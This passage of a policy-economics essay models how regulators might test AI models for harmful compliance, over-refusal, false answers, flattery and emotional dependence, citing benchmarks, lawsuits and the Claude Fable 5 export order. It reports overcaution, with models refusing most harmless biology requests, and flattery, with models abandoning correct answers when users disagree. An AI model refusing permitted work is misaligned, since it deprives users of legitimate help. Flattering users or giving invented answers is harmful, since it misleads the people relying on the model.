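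Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. Guessing then pays only if

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0, which is the same as *p* > *t*.

At a threshold of 75%, each wrong answer loses three points. Guessing on the same 100 questions would earn 20 points and lose 240. Kalai and colleagues want the most popular benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because a separate test for invented facts would have little influence while all the others reward guessing. A regulator's own test would also have little influence unless a bad result had consequences for the developer.

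Users can also reward guessing directly. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* found that they may be happier with an invented answer than with none. Flattery is another source of false answers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study of medical and mathematical questions in which models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed.

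### Who can detect a false answer

A programmer finds out that code is wrong when it fails to run. Lawyers can look up citations, but some have submitted invented cases to courts without checking. A patient who asks about a symptom may be unable to check the answer without seeing a doctor.

Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes parents who allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the medicine that was keeping her alive. If these allegations are true, neither user had a clear sign of the error until it harmed them.

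The number of answers a customer can check matters as much as expertise. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are false and a user checks one answer in ten. After 100 answers, the user still has about a 61% chance of having caught no false ones. A company that checks 1,000 answers will find about 50, which is enough to tell this supplier from one with an error rate of 3%. Large businesses can therefore put pressure on developers that individuals can't, and individuals benefit when they use the same model. But a bank will check answers about banking, so its complaints may not reduce the errors in answers to a patient's medical questions.

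Harm also depends on what the user can do. Williams and Scurrell point out in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) that models that invent facts equally often can do very different amounts of damage, because a false answer to a schoolchild's question rarely moves money or changes a patient's treatment. An average error rate could hide this difference, as an average refusal rate hid biologists' problems.

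Some models have started to guess less. When OpenAI published the paper by Kalai and colleagues, it compared two of its small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The newer model made about a third as many errors, but it would rank lower on a leaderboard that counted only correct answers.

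That is a large improvement on one hard test, but it doesn't show that customers demanded it or that other models followed. The default GPT-5.4-mini in Naveed and Fain's study still gave a wrong final answer about 40% of the time under pressure, although that test is too different from SimpleQA to show a trend. To find out whether error rates have fallen, a tester would need to put the same questions to successive models and report wrong answers separately from refusals to guess. Developers have not always based release decisions on these results. OpenAI said in its account of the GPT-4o update that it had mainly used its tests for invented facts to track progress, and promised that such problems could block a release in future.

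### Emotional dependence and self-harm

A person who relies on a chatbot for comfort is unlikely to cancel the subscription, even if the habit is replacing friends or sleep, so the developer sees a loyal customer. In the most serious cases, families say that a chatbot encouraged someone to end their life.

The family of Adam Raine, a California high school student who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports an allegation that OpenAI used technology to block users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If true, this fits the economic argument, since copyright owners were already suing AI companies and users in distress were not.

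OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing three months later, it said ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) gives both sides.

In January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including Raine's (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and the families' lawyers expected 50 or more. Swift (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could go on for years. In August a different judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the families' side (MLex, *San Francisco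 judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight state attorneys general also sued the company on 14 October, following Florida in June. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. They also allege that it used flattery and imitations of human emotion to keep people engaged and make them dependent. The alleged conduct is close to what Cheng and colleagues would predict from users' preferences.

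Lawsuits, rather than lost subscriptions, seem to have prompted OpenAI to act. On the day the Raines sued, the company published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services. It introduced parental controls about a month later. There was no visible loss of customers during this period. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million that October, up from 500 million in the spring.

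No court had ruled against OpenAI when it announced these changes, so the publicity may have mattered as much as the prospect of paying damages. OpenAI had also said in May, after the GPT-4o episode, that its safety work would focus more on people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, so the lawsuit probably sped up work the company already had some reason to do.

Families can bring these cases because the conversations are saved and show which product was involved. Lawsuits are much less useful against milder harm. Somebody who gradually loses touch with friends has no single injury to sue over and may blame other things. Even in Raine's case, the two sides dispute what caused the death. A tester can avoid that question by simulating long conversations with users in distress and measuring how often each model encourages them, before anyone is hurt.

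### Harm that the price does not reflect

In economics, an internality is a harm that people do to themselves by misjudging their own interest. Guerreiro and colleagues, who take the term from work by Herrnstein and others in 1993, add internalities to their model of an AI developer. Let *u* be a product's value to a user before subtracting *i*, the expected harm to that user. A user who understands the harm will pay at most *u* − *i*, while one who overlooks it will pay as much as *u*.

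Suppose a companion chatbot gives each user $30 of enjoyment a month but does $20 of damage to their sleep and friendships. A user who knows about the damage would pay up to $10 a month, while one who doesn't would pay up to $30. If the developer could remove the harm for $5 per user without making the chatbot less enjoyable, informed users would pay up to $20 more, so the fix would be profitable. Uninformed users would pay nothing extra, so the developer would lose $5 on each of them.

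Markets may do even less to prevent internalities, the harm that users do to themselves, than to prevent harm to outsiders. Guerreiro and colleagues model a developer that bears a small share of the harm to outsiders but none of the internalities. They recommend the same remedy for both, a regulator that controls the AI's release.

Many people would object that adults should be free to judge their own interests. Someone may enjoy a chatbot's praise while knowing that it means little, and a lonely person may be better off with an artificial companion than with none. Regulators can observe what people buy but not how much they benefit, so they may call a choice a mistake merely because they wouldn't make it themselves.

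This objection is a strong argument against forcing a product off the market but a much weaker one against testing it. If a regulator published how often each model sided with users who were in the wrong, adults could still choose the most flattering model, and those who wanted a frank one could find it more easily. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey that asked people what they expected of AI. Respondents mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. A test for falsehoods or flattery can therefore hold a model to its users' own standard.

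Many users are not adults. Williams and Scurrell argue that developers design their tests around a typical adult, although teenagers find it harder to stop a rewarding activity and some older people lose the ability to judge what a machine is. They cite a survey in which 72% of people aged 13 to 17 had used AI companions. The argument that adults can choose for themselves gives little reason to leave these users unprotected.

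A regulator would still have to avoid treating all warmth as an error. Bhattacharjee and colleagues classified each user's claim before deciding whether agreeing with it was inappropriate, so their test doesn't penalise a model for supporting someone who is right. If an informed adult chooses a flattering companion that harms nobody else, the objection holds, and the regulator should leave that choice to them.

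Grouping errors by commercial incentives instead of by whom they harm puts flattery with harmful compliance and splits false answers into those users can check and those they cannot.

| Error | Who bears it | Do users notice it? | Do users reward it? | What the principle implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal of a harmless request | Mostly the user | Yes | No | Leave it to customers, unless it affects few of them or mainly hurts outsiders |
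| Answer weakened without notice | Mostly the user | Rarely | No | Test for it or require disclosure |
| Help with harming somebody else | Outsiders | Yes, but the victim may not | Yes, if they wanted the help | Test for it |
| Flattery | The user and people close to them | Mainly when it is extreme | Often | Test for it and publish the results |
| False answer that is easy to check, such as code that fails | The user | Usually | No | Leave it to customers |
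| False answer that is hard to check, such as medical advice | The user and anyone who depends on them | Often too late | Often, if the alternative is "I don't know" | Test for it |
| Emotional dependence | The user and their family | Slowly, if at all | Yes, by continuing to subscribe | Test for it, starting with products that children use |
| Encouragement of self-harm | The user and their family | Sometimes only the family, afterwards | Possibly, by continuing the conversation | Test for it, unless lawsuits give developers enough reason to prevent it |

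## What a test of one error does to the other

The principle's third premise is that regulators can test for harmful compliance without testing for over-refusal. But a developer could pass such a test just by lowering its model's refusal threshold, which would increase over-refusal. Whether the test does more good than harm depends on how far the developer lowers the threshold and how much harm each type of error does.

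### Finding the best threshold

Among requests that get the same score from a safety classifier, some are harmful and others aren't. The score doesn't separate them, so the system has to either block them all, which wrongs the harmless users, or answer them all, which helps the harmful ones.

Let *p* be the share of all requests that are harmful, *H* the cost of one harmful compliance and *R* the cost of one over-refusal. Let *f*(*x*) be how common a score of *x* is among harmful requests, and *g*(*x*) how common it is among harmless ones. Blocking requests with that score is the better choice if

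*p* × *f*(*x*) × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *g*(*x*) × *R*,

which is the same as

*f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*) > (1 − *p*) × *R* / (*p* × *H*).

The left side is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 5 means the score is five times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. The right side, *K*, is the same for every request. If the likelihood ratio always rises with the score, the best policy is to block every request that scores above the point where the two sides are equal.

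As an invented example, suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. The scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of harmful requests follow the same curve with an average of 3. An over-refusal costs 1 unit and a harmful compliance costs 1,000, so

*K* = (0.999 × 1) / (0.001 × 1,000) = 0.999.

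For two such curves whose averages are *d* apart, the best threshold is *d*/2 + ln(*K*)/*d*. Here the threshold is almost exactly 1.5, halfway between the two averages.

At this threshold, the system refuses 6.7% of the harmless requests and answers 6.7% of the harmful ones. That makes about 66,700 over-refusals and 67 harmful compliances, for a weighted total of about 134,000. Any other threshold would give a higher total, but customers could still reasonably complain about this one, because nearly 99% of the requests the system blocks are harmless. That share is so high because harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones.

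### Thresholds that ignore part of the cost

A developer that bears only 1% of the harm acts as if answering a harmful request did harm of 10 instead of 1,000. It sets its threshold at 3.03, refuses almost no harmless requests and answers 51% of the harmful ones. The total loss rises to about 515,000, and outsiders bear nearly all of it.

Suppose a regulator tests only for harmful compliance and requires the developer to block 99.9% of harmful requests. The developer has to lower its threshold to slightly below zero and refuse 54% of harmless requests. The requirement prevents about 513 harmful compliances but adds about 534,000 over-refusals. The total harm from both errors is about 536,000, slightly higher than if the regulator had done nothing.

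The regulator could instead make the developer pay for all the harm. The developer would then choose the best threshold if it also bore all the losses from over-refusal. But if it bore only 40% of them, because the rest fell on patients or on customers who would never cancel, it would refuse 11.6% of harmless requests.

| Situation | Threshold | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Total cost |
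|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best threshold | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 134,000 |
| Developer bears 1% of the harm | 3.03 | 0.1% | 51% | 515,000 |
| Developer must block 99.9% of harmful requests | −0.09 | 54% | 0.1% | 536,000 |
| Developer pays for all the harm but feels 40% of the cost of over-refusal | 1.19 | 11.6% | 3.5% | 152,000 |

The 99.9% requirement fails because it is too strict. If the regulator instead required blocking 93.3% of harmful requests, a developer that bore little of the harm would set its threshold at exactly 1.5, since each extra refusal would annoy customers for no benefit. The regulator would get the best result without measuring over-refusal.

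But the regulator couldn't have chosen 93.3% without knowing how much harm an over-refusal does. If each over-refusal did 5 units of harm instead of 1, the right pass mark would be 83%. A mark of 99.9% would be right if a harmful compliance did about 118,000 times as much harm as an over-refusal. That ratio is plausible for help with starting a pandemic but not for help with a phishing message. A regulator can therefore skip measuring over-refusal, but it still has to estimate the harm from each over-refusal to set the pass mark.

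Developers may also make their models stricter than the test requires, because test results depend partly on luck. Suppose the test has 200 harmful prompts, and a model fails if it answers more than 13 of them. To have a 99% chance of passing, the developer has to block about 96.6% of harmful requests, which means refusing about 12% of harmless ones. A test with more prompts would reduce this problem, but it would take more of the regulator's limited time.

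### Rewarding only what a test can measure

Economists have studied the same problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

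Their model shows how strong the reward for the measured task should be. Let *B*₁ be the value of a little more effort on the measured task and *B*₂ the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one. Let *s* be how much effort the worker takes away from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. If the test is perfectly accurate and the worker still puts some effort into the unmeasured task without being paid extra for it, the best reward is

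*B*₁ − *s* × *B*₂.

If an extra unit of effort on basic skills is worth 10 but displaces half a unit of effort on creative thinking, which is worth 8 per unit, the reward for basic skills should be 6 (10 minus half of 8). If each task is worth 10 and effort on one fully displaces effort on the other, the best reward is zero, even though the test is accurate and teachers would respond to a reward.

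The two tasks can also help each other, in which case *s* is negative and the reward should be higher than *B*₁. An AI developer tested on harmful compliance can lower the refusal threshold, which reduces that error but makes the system refuse more harmless requests. The developer can also do research that helps a classifier separate harmful from harmless requests, which can reduce both errors. Testing for only one error is much safer if the developer has enough time and reason to choose the research.

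The model also offers some support for leaving over-refusal to customers. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain why fast-food companies give franchisees very strong incentives to sell but typically pay the managers of company-owned restaurants no bonus for sales or profits. Franchisees keep at least 90% of sales revenue, but they also own the restaurant's long-term value and so have a reason to protect it, whereas a manager paid by sales would have a reason to neglect it.

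When customers pay for useful answers and leave over bad refusals, the developer already has a reason to limit over-refusal, so the regulator can penalise harmful compliance heavily. A heavy penalty is riskier when refusals mainly hurt outsiders or a few customers with little influence, because the developer then has less reason to limit them.

This matters most for tests of a single subject. No developer could sell a model that refused every question, but it could sell one that refused only those about virology, because most customers would never notice. That model would also pass a test of dangerous virology questions. Fable 5 came close to refusing a whole subject at launch, when Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries.

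*Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals*, an article by the research organisation TAIRC, recommends a strict limit on severely harmful answers and a separate limit on wrongful refusals, instead of one average score that could hide either problem. Under the principle, customers would have to enforce the limit on wrongful refusals.

### How RefusalBench compared 19 models

A test that scores both errors can rank models very differently from a test that scores only one. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 requests for help with protein design, in 47 sets of three. Each set covers the same kind of work on three proteins: an ordinary human protein, one from a dangerous microbe such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and one that is a toxin or comes from an organism under the strictest controls. The researchers call this last group dual-use, because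 the same work could lead to a treatment or a weapon.

They sent each request five times to 19 models in May 2026, and a panel of AI judges classified nearly all the answers. They then summarised each model with Youden's *J*, a measure that doctors use for diagnostic tests:

*J* = share of dual-use requests refused − share of ordinary requests refused.

A model that refused every dual-use request and no ordinary ones would score 1. A model that refused everything, answered everything, or refused at random would score 0.

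The last column of the table replaces the dual-use requests with 15 explicit requests for something harmful, none of which had a medical or defensive purpose.

| Model | Ordinary requests refused | Dual-use requests refused | *J* | *J* using explicitly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 | 0.421 |
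| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 | 0.013 |

Kimi K2.6 refused nearly everything, so its refusals are weak evidence that a request was dangerous. A regulator that tested only dual-use requests would still rank it above Grok 4.20. The regulator would also miss that refusals of ordinary requests more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7, because both models refused every dual-use request.

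Weidener and colleagues conclude that this change made the model's safeguards worse without making the model safer. That is probably right for requests like those in the benchmark, but the test could have missed a small improvement in safety. With so few dual-use requests, the true refusal rate for each version could be as low as 98.4%. The researchers also didn't disguise dangerous requests, as an attacker might. If a single harmful answer could contribute to a pandemic, even a small improvement could be worth many refusals.

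Youden's *J* can't settle that question because it gives the two error rates equal weight. In the earlier example, *J* is highest at a threshold of 1.5. That threshold also has the lowest cost, but only because a harmful compliance costs about 1,000 times as much as an over-refusal and harmless requests are about 1,000 times as common as harmful ones. If a harmful compliance cost 100,000, the best threshold would have a *J* of only 0.49. So a low *J* can mean either that the classifier is poor or that the developer is rightly very cautious.

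The ranking also depends on which requests a model should refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro seems poor at separating ordinary from dual-use work but very good at recognising explicit requests for harm. Some of the dual-use requests could have come from scientists developing an antidote to a toxin, so refusing them isn't always correct. A regulator would have to decide which of them count as harmful before calculating either error rate.

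Even then, it may be hard to tell whether a model has helped. Nine of the 18 leading models in the study refused fewer than half of the dual-use requests but gave hedged, partial help with at least a tenth of them. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) used two AI judges to classify millions of answers from other models. The judges agreed closely about over-refusal but differed substantially about harmful compliance. Under the principle, regulators would therefore test for harmful compliance, the error that is harder to measure.

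### The export order on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government put pressure on a developer over harmful compliance alone. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the government barred all foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. An official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationalities immediately, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

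The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic, the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also reported that these abilities were not cutting-edge. The government's evidence is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether officials knew of a more serious danger.

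According to Anthropic, the bypass reached only the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that the company blocks on purpose. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, partly to protect against people who disguise what they want. Someone who gets a disguised request past the classifier may then unlock only something in the margin, not the dangerous abilities.

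The threshold example shows why such a margin can be worthwhile. Suppose attackers learn to disguise their requests, so that the average score of a harmful request falls from 3 to 2. With the threshold still at 1.5, the system would answer 31% of harmful requests, and the total cost would be about 375,000. Lowering the threshold to 1.0 would minimize the total cost, reducing it to about 317,000, although the system would then refuse 16% of harmless requests instead of 6.7%.

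Anthropic objected to the standard behind the directive in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), arguing that no developer can yet prevent every bypass and that withdrawing models over narrow ones would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The directive had the effect of a one-sided test with a pass mark close to 100%, though it wasn't a formal test. A single failure cost Anthropic all its revenue from the model, however little harm the failure could do.

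Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 blocked much of their ordinary defensive work, and CyberScoop expected the change to make this worse.

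The government lifted the order on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions in the Commerce Secretary's letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for its models, and report malicious activity. None of the listed conditions concerned over-refusal. The department could also reimpose the restrictions, so Anthropic still had a strong reason to block too much.

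This is the clearest case so far of government pressure to reduce one error making the other worse, but it is only one case, and most of the details come from Anthropic, which didn't publish how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocked. The increase seems to have been partly temporary, since Fable 5.1 later reduced false positives in cybersecurity.

The time limit probably contributed to the problem. Anthropic's most advanced models were off the market, and it had less than three weeks to satisfy the government. A broad safeguard is quicker to build than a precise one, and the August biology update took several weeks to prepare. A regulator that wants developers to find better safeguards has to give them time, at least when the danger isn't immediate.

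### Whether better classifiers remove the trade-off

Supporters of the principle can reply that it is wrong to assume the classifier is fixed. Suppose research increases the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests in the example from 3 to 4. With the threshold at its new best position, both error rates fall from 6.7% to 2.3%, and the total cost falls from 134,000 to about 45,000.

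A strict test can give the developer a strong reason to do this research. Without a test, a developer that bore 1% of the harm would save only about 3,500 units by using the better classifier. If it had to block 99.9% of harmful requests, the better classifier would reduce its refusals of harmless requests from 54% to 18%. That would save it about 354,000 units, assuming customers made it bear the full loss from over-refusal. The regulator would prevent the developer from reducing over-refusal by letting more harmful requests through, so pressure from customers would make it find a better way.

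Comparisons between models suggest that such improvements are possible. Al Hasan and Biswas compared 21 models with published weights and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance. The table shows four of these models, tested on prompts from OR-Bench.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
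| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Qwen did better than Airavata on both errors, so Airavata's developer could in principle have reduced both. This seems to conflict with the strong correlation Cui and colleagues found, but the two studies used different models and different harmless requests. Neither correlation shows what happens when a developer adjusts a single model. Llama and DeepSeek may each have been as good as their developers could make them at the time, with one developer choosing more caution than the other.

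Leading models have also become much better at easy cases. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models it tested refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, a widely used set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. They refused 60% to 98% of the prompts in collections of harmful requests. But they also refused 15% to 45% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer and harder set of harmless requests. The trade-off may therefore persist in subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, where harmful and harmless requests are hardest to tell apart.

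Some quick changes do little to help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models different standing instructions and sent them both kinds of request. They used the same bell-curve model as the example above to estimate how well each model told the two apart and how readily it refused. Every model refused more readily when its instructions emphasised refusing than when they emphasised answering. The instructions had smaller and less consistent effects on how well models told the requests apart, although some models were much better at this than others. The three leading commercial models each received only about 30 requests, so the result is less certain for them.

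A developer that has to pass a test next week can add an instruction to refuse more requests, but distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately generally takes a better model or classifier. This is a reason to give developers advance notice of a test and retest them later, so that they can replace a crude safeguard with a more precise one.

### Charging for harm instead of setting a pass mark

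Regulators could also avoid choosing a pass mark by charging developers for harmful compliance. In the example, a developer that had to pay the full 1,000 for each harmful answer would itself choose the threshold of 1.5. The regulator would need to know how much harm the answers do, but not how much over-refusal costs, because the developer would learn that from customers. If a better classifier became available, the developer would adjust its threshold without waiting for the regulator to revise the mark.

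The regulator wouldn't see most harmful answers, so it would have to estimate the charge from a test. If a model answered 6.7% of the test's harmful prompts and received about 1,000 harmful requests a year, the charge at 1,000 units per harmful answer would be 6.7% × 1,000 × 1,000, or 67,000 units. This assumes that the test prompts resemble real attacks and that somebody can estimate the number of attacks. Both are difficult, especially for rare attacks.

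A charge would also have to depend on how serious the failure was. After the export order, Anthropic began drafting a way to score bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores are based on how much a bypass adds to what people can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. A regulator could use similar scores to set penalties. A narrow bypass that revealed nothing new would cost a developer much less than one that exposed a model's most dangerous abilities, so the developer would have less reason to block everything remotely suspicious.

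Charges work badly for catastrophes because of limited liability. A strict pass mark may be better for those harms, and the example suggests that the over-refusals it causes can be justified. For ordinary harms, such as fraud, a charge is less likely than a strict pass mark to make developers refuse far too much.

However, a charge relies more on customers than a well-chosen pass mark does. With a mark of 93.3%, the developer in the example stops at the best threshold even if customers punish over-refusal only weakly, because it has no reason to block more than the mark requires. With a charge for the full harm, weak pressure from customers leads it to refuse too much, which is why over-refusals rose to 11.6% when the developer bore only 40% of the loss they caused.

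The regulator could bring the threshold back to 1.5 by reducing the charge to 40% of the harm. This follows Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to weaken the reward for a measured task when it draws effort away from an unmeasured one. But a lower charge would give the developer less reason to improve its classifier, and the regulator would have to find out how much of over-refusal's cost customers pass on.

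## What governments and independent evaluators test now

A regulator following the principle would test for harmful compliance and set no limit on over-refusal. China's national standard sets limits on both. The British and American government institutes concentrate on harmful compliance, as the principle recommends, but the British institute's stated reasons are unrelated to customers.

### China's limits on both errors

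China's standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard mainly covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports their registration with the authorities. Its drafters included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

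A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to draw out illegal or "unhealthy" content, but "all other questions shall be answered". An appendix of reference methods includes a test for each half of this rule and a third test of what the answers contain.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
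| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |
| Questions covering 31 safety risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |

Testers have to choose the samples at random and check the refusals by hand. The banks need updating at least once a month.

A company can't always pass both refusal tests by moving its threshold. The best threshold in the earlier example with two bell curves, which blocked 93.3% of harmful requests and 6.7% of harmless ones, narrowly fails both. A threshold that blocked 95% of the harmful requests would also block 8.8% of the harmless ones, while one that blocked only 5% of the harmless requests would catch 91% of the harmful ones. To pass both tests, the company has to improve its classifier until the gap between the averages grows from 3 to about 3.3.

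In practice the gap would need to be wider, to allow for bad luck. With 300 questions, the limit is 15 wrongful refusals. To have a 99% chance of staying within it, a model would need a true wrongful refusal rate of about 2.8%.

Easy questions would make the test easier to pass than these figures suggest. Companies can use the standard to assess themselves, and a company that wrote its own questions would have little reason to include borderline cases. The refusal test also ignores how useful the answers are, so a model could pass by answering every question about Chinese history with a slogan. CSET adds that it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures, because competition is fierce and companies replace their models quickly.

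The standard also covers some errors that users can't easily detect. In services such as medical information and psychological counselling, it treats grossly inaccurate answers and answers that "cannot help the user" as safety risks. A vague medical answer can therefore be a safety failure, just as the FDA sometimes treated a useless drug as unsafe. Services suitable for children must also let guardians set limits, such as how long children can use them.

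### When a demand for refusals needs a second test

The questions a Chinese model should refuse cover 17 risks. Eight concern what the standard calls socialist core values, such as inciting subversion, undermining national unity or harming the national image. The other nine are kinds of discrimination, including by gender, age, occupation and health. The questions it should answer cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, along with gender, age, occupation and health. The two lists overlap heavily, so China tests for over-refusal on many of the subjects where it also requires refusals.

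Without the second list, a company worried about getting one sentence wrong about a revolutionary hero could refuse every question about heroes. Customers could do little about it, because every domestic rival would have the same reason to refuse.

The clauses on refusal don't explain why they are limited to these subjects. The government may want to offset the caution that its own rules cause. It may also want models to give an approved account of the country's history and institutions, which they can't do if they refuse to discuss them. Either motive would explain the choice of subjects without implying a general concern for customers. The minimum list leaves out biology and cybersecurity, where users of Claude Fable 5 complained about refusals. In practice, China may therefore be closer to the principle than it first appears, because it tests for over-refusal where customers have no alternative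 and does little checking elsewhere.

A government can demand refusals without also testing whether models block harmless requests, provided customers can switch to a model that doesn't. The American export order on Fable 5 put heavy pressure on one developer to block more, but a programmer whose harmless requests were blocked could switch to a model from OpenAI or Google. If the government had put the same pressure on every leading developer, that programmer, much like a user in China, would have had little to gain by switching.

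Broad rules need a limit on over-refusal much more than narrow ones. A rule against harming the national image could affect almost any question about politics, while a rule against helping people to grow a particular pathogen affects few harmless questions.

### What British, American and European testers look for

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers assess their safeguards in five steps: state what the safeguards must prevent, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. One example requirement is that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks. A developer could meet this requirement by blocking every question about computer security, and the five steps don't include counting the harmless requests that the safeguards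 block.

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes a way to use test results to decide whether to release a model. A red team first estimates how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. A risk model then estimates how much real misuse that effort would deter, based on tests of the AI model's dangerous abilities and assumptions about likely attackers. The developer keeps measuring the risk after release, because people find new ways around safeguards.

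*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out a hypothetical developer's full argument that its model does not raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a set threshold. The example allows the developer one month to notice a growing risk and respond before it crosses the threshold, though the paper calls this period arbitrary.

A risk threshold limits over-refusal indirectly, because a developer that has met it has no safety reason to block more. But the calculation doesn't distinguish between a developer that met the threshold with an accurate classifier and one that met it by blocking whole subjects. The institute does mention that the benefits of deploying a model change over time, and that developers may then need to revisit their assumptions.

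The AI Security Institute says it tests models independently because this can give a fuller picture of their abilities and safeguards than developers' own tests. For example, it can tell a developer in which areas a model "complies with explicitly harmful requests". This justifies testing for harmful compliance, but it doesn't justify ignoring refusals of harmless requests. The institute may also measure more than it publishes. Vidgen and colleagues note that it keeps details of its methods confidential to stop developers from manipulating the results.

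Its American counterpart, CAISI, has had a similar focus in its recent work. During the export order, CAISI tested how strong Fable 5's safeguards were. It also joined the British institute in testing whether Kimi K3 would carry out cyberattacks.

According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them under standardised protocols. Most over-refusals are probably too minor to count as a systemic risk. A possible exception would be a widely used model whose refusals stopped thousands of hospitals from repairing their security.

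In the United States, private auditors will soon check developers too. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's company signed a voluntary agreement in September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They promised internal controls on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and on models that gain access to computer systems in unintended ways, but the agreement doesn't list over-refusal as a risk. An internal team and an outside auditor will each check that the controls work and report to an independent board committee.

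### Independent evaluators and their reasons

Vidgen and colleagues left over-refusal out of the MLCommons benchmark for lack of resources, but they warned that over-refusal could lead to censorship and restrict free expression. If they are right, some of the harm falls on public debate, which customers have little reason to pay to protect.

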